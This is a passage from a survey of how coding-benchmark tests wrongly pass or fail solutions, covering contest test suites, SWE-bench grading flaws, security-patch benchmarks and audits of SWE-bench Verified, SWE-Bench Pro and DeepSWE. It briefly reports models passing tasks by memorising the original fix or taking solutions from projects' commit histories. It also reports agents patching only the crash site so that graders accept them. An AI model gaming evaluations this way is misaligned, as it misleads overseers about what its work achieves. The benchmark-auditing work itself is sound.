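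The stricter tests also gave better results in a small training experiment. Qwen3-4B solved 38.5% of 105 LiveCodeBench problems before reinforcement learning, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with HardTests. The gap between the two trained models is fewer than three problems. It was larger when each model had ten attempts per problem, with 57.1% solved after training with TACO's tests and 64.8% after training with HardTests.

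### Refining tests from their mistakes

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, use the errors of a test suite to improve it.

1. GPT-5 reads a problem and writes a generator, a checker and a set of commands for producing inputs.
2. The researchers run the resulting tests on solutions already labelled correct or wrong.
3. GPT-5 receives a report of the false positives, the false negatives and any crashes.
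4. It looks for the causes and edits the generator and commands.
5. The process stops when TPR reaches 95% and TNR reaches 90%, or after three rounds of revision.

They then compared several suites on about 11 million solutions:

| Test suite | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+, 25 tests per problem | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeContests+, 97 tests per problem | 83.8% | 89.4% |
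| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests-O, before any feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| CodeContests-O, after three rounds | 89.4% | 90.9% |

The results in the last row may be somewhat inflated, because the solutions used for the final measurement include those that supplied the feedback. The row above doesn't have this problem and already matches or beats every earlier suite on both measures. The training results don't depend on that measurement either. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 25.1% on LiveCodeBench to 27.1% when trained with the original CodeContests tests, 29.6% with the largest CodeContests+ suite and 34.6% with CodeContests-O.

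Some of these figures conflict with earlier ones. If 4,000 of 10,166 problems had a TPR of 10% or less, the average TPR could not exceed about 65%, yet Cai and colleagues measured 85.2% for the original tests. For HardTests they measured 68.1%, while He and colleagues found 93.0% on human submissions. The studies used different samples of problems and solutions, and Cai and colleagues discarded any "correct" solution that failed a problem's public examples. The method of comparing outputs also affects TPR, since adding a checker raised it on every dataset they tried.

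A single method's error rate can vary widely between problem sets. *AutoCode* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 14.1% on a set of 7,538 problems and 1.2% on another set of 720.

### Soundness and discrimination

A test suite is sound if it never fails a correct program, and it discriminates well if it fails most wrong ones. These goals don't conflict in principle, because a test with a legal input, the right expected output, a fair checker and a reasonable time limit cannot fail a correct program, however obscure the input is. Cai and colleagues suggest that HardTests has a low TPR because it concentrates on edge cases, but an edge case can lower the TPR only if something else about the test is wrong.

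A submission has to pass every test, and in practice some tests are faulty. If each test had an independent 0.1% chance of failing a correct program, the TPR would be 0.999ⁿ for *n* tests, or about 98% for 25 tests and 91% for 97. The measured drop for CodeContests+ was only 1.8 points, probably because faults cluster. For instance, a bad checker affects every test for its problem, so adding more tests lowers the TPR only slightly.

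Lengthening the suite from 25 to 97 tests fails another 1.8% of correct submissions and catches another 3.3% of wrong ones. If more than about 64% of a model's submissions are correct, the longer suite gives more wrong verdicts overall than the shorter one. A longer suite that works well for a weak model can therefore become the worse choice as models improve, unless its developers repair the tests that fail correct work.

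### When the judge's labels are wrong

All these measurements rely on the online judge's verdict, which shows only that a submission passed the judge's own tests. Codeforces lets contestants "hack" a rival's accepted program by finding an input on which it fails. *Codehacks* (2025) collects successful hacks, each of which exposes a bug that the existing tests missed.

Suppose a judge has labelled 1,000 submissions correct, but 30 of them contain bugs that its tests miss. A perfect new suite would fail those 30 and receive a measured true positive rate of 97%, while a weaker suite with the same gaps as the judge would score 100%. The measurement penalizes a suite for being stricter than the judge. In a refinement loop, the 30 buggy submissions would appear in the report as false negatives, and the model might remove the inputs that exposed the bugs.

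Requiring accepted solutions to agree on the expected output can also discard tricky inputs. Suppose each accepted solution has an independent 3% chance of failing on a certain input. The chance that 30 such solutions are all correct is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, so requiring unanimous agreement would discard the input about 60% of the time. A looser rule would keep more of these inputs but make it more likely that a wrong expected output is stored.

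As with near-miss variants, "wrong" labels are more trustworthy than "correct" ones. They are unreliable mainly when a test is faulty or when a program runs close to the time limit and may pass on a faster computer. Shi and colleagues built a system that generates inputs for submissions that the judge rejects but a dataset's tests accept. Experts inspected 600 of these inputs and found that all were legal and exposed real failures. The new inputs bring the dataset's verdicts into line with the judge's, but Shi and colleagues don't look for bugs in programs that the judge accepts.

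*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) sends submissions to the online judges instead of building its own tests, so its grades have the same gaps as the judges' tests. This is also too slow for reinforcement learning, as He and colleagues point out, because training needs so many verdicts.

### Searching for inputs on which programs disagree

Comparing submissions with each other requires no labels. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find a legal input on which two candidate programs for the same problem produce different outputs. The model can run both programs and use the results to revise its attempt before it submits an input generator. During reinforcement learning, it received a reward of +1 if the outputs differed, 0 if they matched and −1 if the input was illegal.

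The main use of the trained model's inputs is choosing among many attempts at the same problem. All 64 candidate programs run on each input, every program in the largest group with matching outputs gets a vote, and the program with the most votes is selected. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a randomly chosen candidate from one model was correct 62.8% of the time. Voting on random inputs raised this to 70.2%, and voting on the trained model's inputs raised it to 74.5%. On OJBench, a harder benchmark, voting on the trained model's inputs was only 0.8 points better than voting on random ones.

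The same search can find false positives in a benchmark. In one problem, a player repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a list and scores the difference between them. Two programs passed all the benchmark's tests, but for the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one gave a best total of 159 and the other 167. The highest possible total is 159, reached by removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79. The second program ignored the rule that the numbers must be neighbours when they are removed.

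The disagreement alone did not show which program was wrong. Someone had to work that out from the rules, and on a problem with several right answers, both programs might have been correct. The majority vote picks a wrong answer whenever most candidates make the same mistake. If all of them make it, no input can produce a disagreement.

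## Wrong code changes that pass a repository's tests

A task from a code repository usually comes with one solution, the gold patch, and the few tests its developers wrote for it, whereas a contest problem comes with many submissions that an online judge has already labelled. To find out how often wrong patches pass a repository's tests, researchers have had to write new tests or ask people to read the patches.

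### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench and its subset SWE-bench Verified use the same procedure:

1. The grader takes the project as it stood before the developers' fix and applies the submitted patch.
2. It adds the changes that the developers made to their test files.
3. It runs those test files and no others.
4. A small program called a parser reads the printed log and records which tests passed.
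5. The patch counts as correct if every fail-to-pass test now passes and every pass-to-pass test still does.

The third step leaves out the rest of the project's tests, which 68 of 877 passing patches failed when Wang and colleagues ran them.

The parser can also go wrong. Each project has its own, averaging 23 lines of code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Django task in which the log entry for one test spans two lines, with the test's name on the first and a comment, "Regression for #9362", on the second. The parser recorded the comment as the test's name. With a corrected parser and no new tests, 79 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified turned out to be wrong, as did 64 on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench with 300 tasks that are more self-contained.

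### Why a test for one fix lets other mistakes through

Developers add a test to confirm their own fix and to catch the bug if it returns. For this, the test only has to fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so the developers have no reason to make it reject other, incorrect fixes that nobody has proposed.

One issue for seaborn, a plotting library, is about making a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The developers' test removes the values in the same rows of both. IBM's agent SWE-1.0 submitted a patch that drops missing values from x and y separately. On the test's data, both lists shrink by the same amount, so the function works. If only x has a gap, the lists have different lengths and the function stops with an error.

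Writing a test that separates the old code from the gold patch is much easier than writing one that separates right patches from wrong ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using results from SWEPatchTest, a benchmark for model-written tests. The benchmark has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches besides the gold ones, or about 133 per task. In the best configuration, the model's tests failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch for 59.29% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong for only 9.21% of tasks. This standard is harsh, since one wrong verdict on a sampled patch is enough to fail it. The labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

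### PatchDiff: searching for a difference from the gold patch

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to write tests that tell a submitted patch from the gold patch.

1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of function calls that leads to the changed code.
2. It picks up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code. Developers usually have definite expectations about how such functions behave.
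3. For each function, the model GPT-4o-mini reads both patches and the surrounding code. It writes ten test files, each meant to pass under one patch and fail under the other, and gets up to two chances to repair tests that fail under both.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

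Ordinary test generators, which try to run as much code as possible, did poorly at finding differences between a patch and the gold patch. Of 133 patches, the model-based generator CoverUp wrote tests for 40, and none of those tests revealed a difference. PatchDiff wrote tests for 117 and found a difference for 56.

Across all 877 passing patches from three coding tools, PatchDiff found a difference for 260, or 29.6%. The project's own tests, even when all of them ran, had missed 215 of these. But a difference is not necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand:

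| Finding | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: breaks something unrelated to the issue | 11 |
| Wrong: fixes only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: makes an unnecessary change that alters behaviour | 3 |
| Wrong: contains a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

One of the undecided patches is for matplotlib, another plotting library, which crashed when a user saved a figure for later use. The submitted patch removes the figure's link to its drawing surface before saving and doesn't restore it after loading. With the gold patch, the link works after loading. The only fix requested in the issue is to stop the crash, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

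If the sample, which had 22 wrong patches, is representative, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff found no difference. These two groups make up about 11% of the 877 passing patches, and counting them as failures lowers the three tools' scores by about six percentage points. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

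### UTBoost: adding tests from the issue description

UTBoost uses GPT-4o to generate new tests from the issue, the project's code and the original tests, without using any particular submission. GPT-4o narrows down where a new test belongs, first to a few files, then to functions and then to lines, and writes 61 candidate versions per task. If the gold patch and a submitted patch give different results on the new tests, two of the researchers review the case.

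One study found 36 SWE-bench tasks with insufficient tests, 23 of them in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with 13 in both. It also identified 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had passed, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. The 26 tasks in Verified are only about 5% of that benchmark, but a later system that deliberately looked for weaknesses found many more.

### SWE-ABS: writing wrong patches to find the gaps

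*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens each task's tests in two stages. The first is meant to run more of the relevant code, and the second to catch mistakes that the first stage's tests miss.

1. **Draft.** GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes further tests for unusual cases.
2. **Remove details tied to the gold patch.** The model looks for tests that demand something the issue never asked for, such as an exact error message or a particular order of results. It loosens them and confirms that the gold patch still passes.
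3. **Find the relevant lines.** A technique called program slicing starts from the lines that the gold patch changed. It follows the flow of data and control in both directions to find the lines that affect them and the lines they affect. To keep this manageable, it stays within the same function or class.
4. **Cover those lines.** The model writes tests for any relevant lines that no test has run.
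5. **Write wrong patches.** The model writes up to two mutants per task, which must differ in behaviour from the gold patch but still pass the developers' tests.
6. **Label them.** Three models judge whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the gold patch, and the majority decides.
7. **Repair the tests.** If a mutant labelled as different passes the new tests, the model writes a test that rejects it and accepts the gold patch. If a mutant labelled as equivalent fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

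In one astropy task, for example, a file reader should treat the word "NO" as missing data regardless of capitalization. A mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passes the developers' tests, which use only "NO" and "no".

The paper's main example is a Django task, django-10973. Django must start PostgreSQL's command-line program and pass it the password through an environment variable, which must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The developers' test uses only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 submitted patches passed without the conversion. These patches fail the strengthened tests, which include a numeric password.

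The numbers below are for patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. A task counts as strengthened if at least one patch that used to pass now fails.

| Tests added | Tasks strengthened, of 500 | Average fall in score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests | 10 | 0.70 |
| SWE-ABS, first draft only | 190 | 10.34 |
| SWE-ABS, with tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.30 |
| SWE-ABS, with tests against mutants as well | 251 | 14.56 |

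The complete suite strengthened 50.2% of the tasks and rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place. Most of the effect came from GPT-5's first draft. Covering the remaining relevant lines strengthened only eight more tasks, while the mutants led to another 53. This fits the earlier finding that running a line is not enough to detect an error in it.

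Yu, Cao and colleagues report a 25-fold improvement over UTBoost, relative to the 10 tasks in the table. UTBoost's own evaluation, on an earlier set of patches, had found 26 tasks with insufficient tests in the same benchmark. The improvement over that figure is about tenfold.

They also strengthened 97 of 150 tasks (64.7%) from SWE-Bench Pro. This doesn't show that Pro has weaker tests than Verified, because a task can count as strengthened only if it has passing patches. All 150 Pro tasks came from those that at least one agent had solved, while the 500 tasks in Verified may include some that no agent solved.

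### How many of the rejected patches are really wrong

Some of the rejections are clearly right. One Django issue concerns the "Save as new" button, which creates a copy of a record and should appear for any user with permission to add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change existing records, which hid the button from users who could add records but not change them. In another case, a patch for the documentation tool Sphinx turned the valid Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is a syntax error.

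The password example is less clear. A numeric password does cause trouble without the conversion, but according to Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary, the issue requires only a change in how Django passes the password along. A patch that handles every text password arguably resolves the issue.

The three-model vote agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 randomly chosen mutants. This supports the labels that guided the new tests, but it doesn't measure how often those tests reject correct submissions, because the models vote only on mutants. The 98% may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5 was told to write only wrong patches. Most mutants probably did differ from the gold patch, so a judge that always answered "different" would also have scored well.

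The same instructions make it harder to catch tests that are too strict. A correct mutant can reveal such a test by failing it, but the model produces correct mutants only by accident. In one published example, the mutant differs from the gold patch only in a missing comment. Such a near-copy cannot show that a test rejects correct patches that work differently, so the near-miss procedure requires correct variants with a different implementation.

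Yu, Cao and colleagues therefore checked all 500 tasks by hand and found new tests tied to the gold patch in 53 of them. One task concerns the testing tool pytest, which crashed when it tried to display raw bytes. The gold patch happens to cut the displayed value to 42 characters, and a new test required every solution to use the same limit. The researchers revised or removed such tests before calculating the results.

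The paper's 10.6% "false negative rate" (53 of 500) is the share of tasks that had an overly strict test before the repairs, not the share of correct patches that the final tests reject. When the researchers excluded those 53 tasks, the tests on the other 447 still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of all 11,041, so most of the rejections would remain even if every repaired test were still faulty.

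The true share of wrong patches among the 2,184 is unknown. Measuring it directly would require inspecting rejected patches and counting the correct ones. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches, but they sorted them by type of error (47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes and 18 others) and had no category for correct patches. When Yu, Cao and colleagues presented the work at the ICML 2026 conference, they reported 46 logic errors and 29 incomplete fixes instead. Wang and colleagues allowed themselves to answer "uncertain" and did so for two-thirds of the patches they inspected.

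Older evidence suggests that tests based on a reference solution don't necessarily reject many correct patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues discuss a study of 638 patches for Java bugs, in which randomly generated tests took their expected results from the corrected program. The tests rejected 16 of the 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and six were correct, so the tests wrongly rejected about 2.4% of the correct patches. SWE-ABS uses a different method on different code, so its rate of wrong rejections could be higher or lower.

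### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

METR used human reviewers instead of new tests. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five AI models, of which 265 had passed SWE-bench's grader and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human pull requests, without knowing which pull requests were written by humans and which by AI.

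The projects had already merged all 47 human pull requests, but the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them this time. Such disagreement is common. In a study that Wu, Feng and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62.4%.

To allow for this, METR divided the merge rate for AI patches by 68%. For example, if maintainers merged 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

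The size of the adjusted gap depends on the acceptance rate for human patches, a baseline estimated from only 47 patches. The two published gaps imply an average automated score of roughly 58% and an unadjusted merge rate of roughly 23%. With so few reviews, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

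A refusal to merge doesn't always mean the code is wrong. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Two reasons concern function: the patch fails to resolve the issue or has bugs, or it breaks other code. A third is poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a style that doesn't follow the project's conventions.

The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated grader more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches didn't resolve the issue. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that many attempts went from failing the automated grader to falling short only on code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. The 24-point gap therefore doesn't measure how many patches malfunction. METR also notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas human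 developers usually revise their work after feedback.

The studies of SWE-bench Verified give different percentages partly because they ask different questions:

| Check | Question | Share of passing patches that fail the check |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's tests | Does the patch break something the developers already test? | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff | Does it behave differently from the gold patch? | 29.6% |
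| PatchDiff and human inspection | Is it certainly wrong? | about 11% |
| SWE-ABS | Does it fail new tests that the gold patch passes? | 19.8% |
| METR's maintainers | Would a maintainer decline to merge it as it stands? | about half, after adjustment |

The maintainers' review differs from the other checks in more than strictness. A clumsy but correct patch would pass SWE-ABS but might fail the review. A maintainer can also miss a fault that a test would expose, especially since METR's reviewers could not run the projects' usual automated checks.

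### Security patches that only stop the crash

Many security benchmarks check patches even more narrowly. A report of a security flaw often includes a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program. The grader applies the patch, runs the program on that input and checks that it no longer crashes. Some graders also run the project's existing tests. A patch can pass both checks by blocking only that one route to the crash.

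*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the program treated the empty list as text. The developers corrected the check that caused this. Another possible patch raises an error whenever either endpoint isn't text. This also stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting the text to a number. Only the test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

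The researchers collected 112 bugs of this kind from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They graded each patch with the crash input, the existing tests and the developers' new tests:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

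Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases, but 33 of those patches (32.7%) failed the developers' new tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises anyone choosing an AI patching tool to ask whether its score also depends on tests the maintainers wrote.

SWE-bench grades patches with the same kind of tests as the developers' new ones, and it still passes many wrong patches. A security benchmark that leaves these tests out lacks even that check. But such tests can also fail a sound patch that takes another approach, so some of the 33 may be acceptable.

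Another experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 either a description of the bug alone or the description plus the code that triggered the crash. For the 62 bugs in Go, adding the code raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 69.4% to 95.2%, or 16 more patches. The share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%, or four more patches.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on flaws that are hard to fix at the point where the program crashes. A crash report includes a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time. In all 213 tasks, the flaw is in a C or C++ program and its proper fix lies outside those functions.

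In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler should pack a call's arguments into a single list when there are 15 or more. A wrong number in one of the compiler's conditions sometimes prevented this, so another part of the program treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the condition. An AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list. The flaw could still cause a crash through other functions, and if the first argument happened to be a real list, the program passed the check and silently used the wrong arguments.

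PatchBench tries to catch such patches with two additional checks. The first runs the patched program on more crash inputs, which a tool generates by varying the original. The second runs it on harmless inputs and on the project's tests. For the harmless inputs, this check also compares the program's state with that of a version with the reference patch.

| Check | Success rate of the top three agents |
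|---|---|
| Original crash input only | over 97% |
| Several crash inputs | 75–82% |
| Several crash inputs and normal behaviour | about half |

Across 11 agents, the score based on the original crash input was on average 1.83 times the score under all the checks. The ratio would probably be smaller for security flaws in general, because PatchBench selects flaws for which a patch at the crash site is most likely to be wrong. Comparing the program's state with that of the reference version could also reject some valid fixes. Even the larger set of crash inputs doesn't guarantee that the flaw is gone. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch may pass every check of this type while the flaw remains reachable by another path.

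Security graders also fail correct patches, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the code. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber and, as instructed, updated a test to cover the fix. The developers had edited the same part of that test file, so the edits conflicted when the grader tried to add their version, and the grader recorded the patch as a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

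## Correct solutions that fail because tests expect one implementation

The tests that developers write to confirm their own fix accept some wrong patches, and they can also reject correct ones. A correct patch can fail when a test depends on choices specific to the developer's fix, such as a function's name or the wording of a message.

### Names, features and values that the task never mentions

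The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. In the issue, a user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers put part of their fix into a new function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, and their test file imports that function by name. If a model's patch handles type hints correctly but names its function differently, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. OpenAI used this task in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified as an example of a "narrow" test, one that enforces a detail of the implementation.

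OpenAI cites sympy-18199 as an example of a "wide" test, which checks features missing from the task description. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The task description covers only one issue, that the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this together with two other issues, and the new version also works when p isn't prime. The tests in SWE-bench Verified cover the whole change, so models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

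A test can also require one particular value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes django-16667, in which a date field crashes when a request contains an enormous year. According to the issue, a patch only needs to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the function returns exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would be reasonable but would fail the test.

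Some models pass such tests because they have memorized the original fix. The tests for django-14725 require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible.

### How many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are affected

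For the February audit, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict about the implementation (narrow) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description omits (wide) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** |

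The 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 kept failing.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) of the research group Epoch AI had judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, at 5% to 10% of all tasks. For *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, they inspected by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and found 14 (35%) invalid. If the same share held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. Including tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

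The two assessments conflict, since OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. They differ mainly because the reviewers judged hard tasks differently, not because OpenAI reviewed more of them. If only 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks had been faulty, the total would have been 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain say they applied a strict standard to estimate an upper bound. In one task they rejected, the issue mentions only negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. OpenAI's count, which puts the error rate well above 10%, deserves more weight because several engineers reviewed each task.

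*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* is the only one of these studies to cover all 500 tasks. It used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as over-strict only if both models judged that at least one such fix would fail. On tasks already known to be over-strict or fair, the pair flagged 100 of 112 over-strict tasks and 4 of 94 fair ones.

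| Study of SWE-bench Verified | Tasks examined | Faulty tasks found | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five leading systems all failed | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16% |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | all 500 | 117 | 23% |

The formula for correcting a score for grader error also applies here, and it barely changes the 23% when used with the two models' measured error rates. But those rates come from clear-cut cases, and the models may do worse on borderline tasks. The models also couldn't see the project's code, which sometimes shows how to handle a detail that the issue doesn't specify.

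In the same study, over-strict tests were concentrated among hard tasks. The pair flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems had solved, compared with 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved.

### Grading the failed patches again

A flag means that a task's tests would reject some correct fix, but the submitted patches that failed may still be wrong. To check, the researchers collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks. Without seeing the patches, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the task description didn't support. The researchers accepted the revised tests only if the unfixed code still failed and the gold patch and previously successful patches still passed. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the revised tests.

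Weaker tests pass more patches even when the original tests were fair, so the researchers also had the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had failed the original tests on these tasks, 120 (29%) passed the loosened ones. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120. On four of those five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test was right to check.

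Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong patches too. If all of them were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. That is the most these systems could have lost to over-strict tests on the flagged tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it published an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

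- AI agents with access to each project's code investigated every task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task independently. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so they would be too low if the filter missed any broken ones.

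The faults fall into four main categories:

| Category | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require details of the implementation that the prompt does not specify. |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits requirements that the tests enforce and a reader could not reasonably infer. |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the feature, so incomplete work can pass. |
| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. |

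In February, OpenAI had called the faults in the first two rows narrow tests and wide tests. The new name for wide tests implies that the prompt is at fault, but a designer can fix the mismatch by changing either the prompt or the tests.

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken also covers low-coverage tests, which can let incorrect solutions pass, so it can't be used as an estimate of over-strict tests alone. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage. It was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review. If all of these tasks were among those judged broken, excluding them leaves about 180 broken tasks in the engineers' review and 170 in the agent-assisted review, each roughly a quarter of the benchmark.

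Models pass some of the broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to between 8% and 14% of the benchmark. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, and good guesses or copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

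The two model judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks as over-strict, more than the quarter implied by OpenAI's reviews. The study had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be fair, so nobody knows how often the judges were wrong on this benchmark. OpenAI's agents could also check whether the surrounding code settled an ambiguity.

### Datacurve's audit and its own benchmark

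In May 2026, Datacurve measured how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests give wrong verdicts. It drew 30 random tasks from the benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each, for up to 900 trials. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

The figures almost certainly mean that 8.5% of all trials were wrong solutions that passed and 24% were correct solutions that failed. Together these make 32.5%, which matches VentureBeat's report that roughly a third of all verdicts were wrong. The wording suggests a false positive rate of 8.5% among wrong solutions and a false negative rate of 24% among correct ones, but the overall error rate would then lie between those two figures and could not reach a third.

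The difference matters a great deal. Suppose the tests passed half of the trials:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 41.5% | 24.0% | 65.5% |
| Wrong solutions | 8.5% | 26.0% | 34.5% |

The tests would then have failed 37% of the correct solutions (24.0 out of 65.5) and passed 25% of the wrong ones (8.5 out of 34.5). Both rates are much higher than the press wording suggests.

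These figures are averages over ten configurations and don't apply equally to each. For example, if a model passes 80.3% of its trials, at most 19.7% of them can be correct solutions that failed. The 900 trials cover only 30 tasks, and a single unfair test can produce up to 30 false negatives, so the results depend heavily on which tasks Datacurve sampled. In some of the disagreements, the judge may be wrong rather than the tests.

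Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro, since it published the audit while launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. It reported that DeepSWE's tests accepted wrong solutions in 0.3% of cases and rejected correct ones in 1.1%. These low rates suggest that the judge doesn't disagree with every test suite, but DeepSWE's tasks may be easier to judge if their descriptions are more complete.

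DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its creators wrote each task from scratch instead of taking it from a project's history. They also wrote each task's tests by hand to check what the program does rather than how a solution is built.

Within days of DeepSWE's launch, an outside programmer checked whether its reference solutions passed their own tests (Kim, 2026, *Auditing DeepSWE*). All 113 failed on the first run. Kim found that the testing machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, 109 solutions passed. The other four failed again when Kim ran each one alone. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

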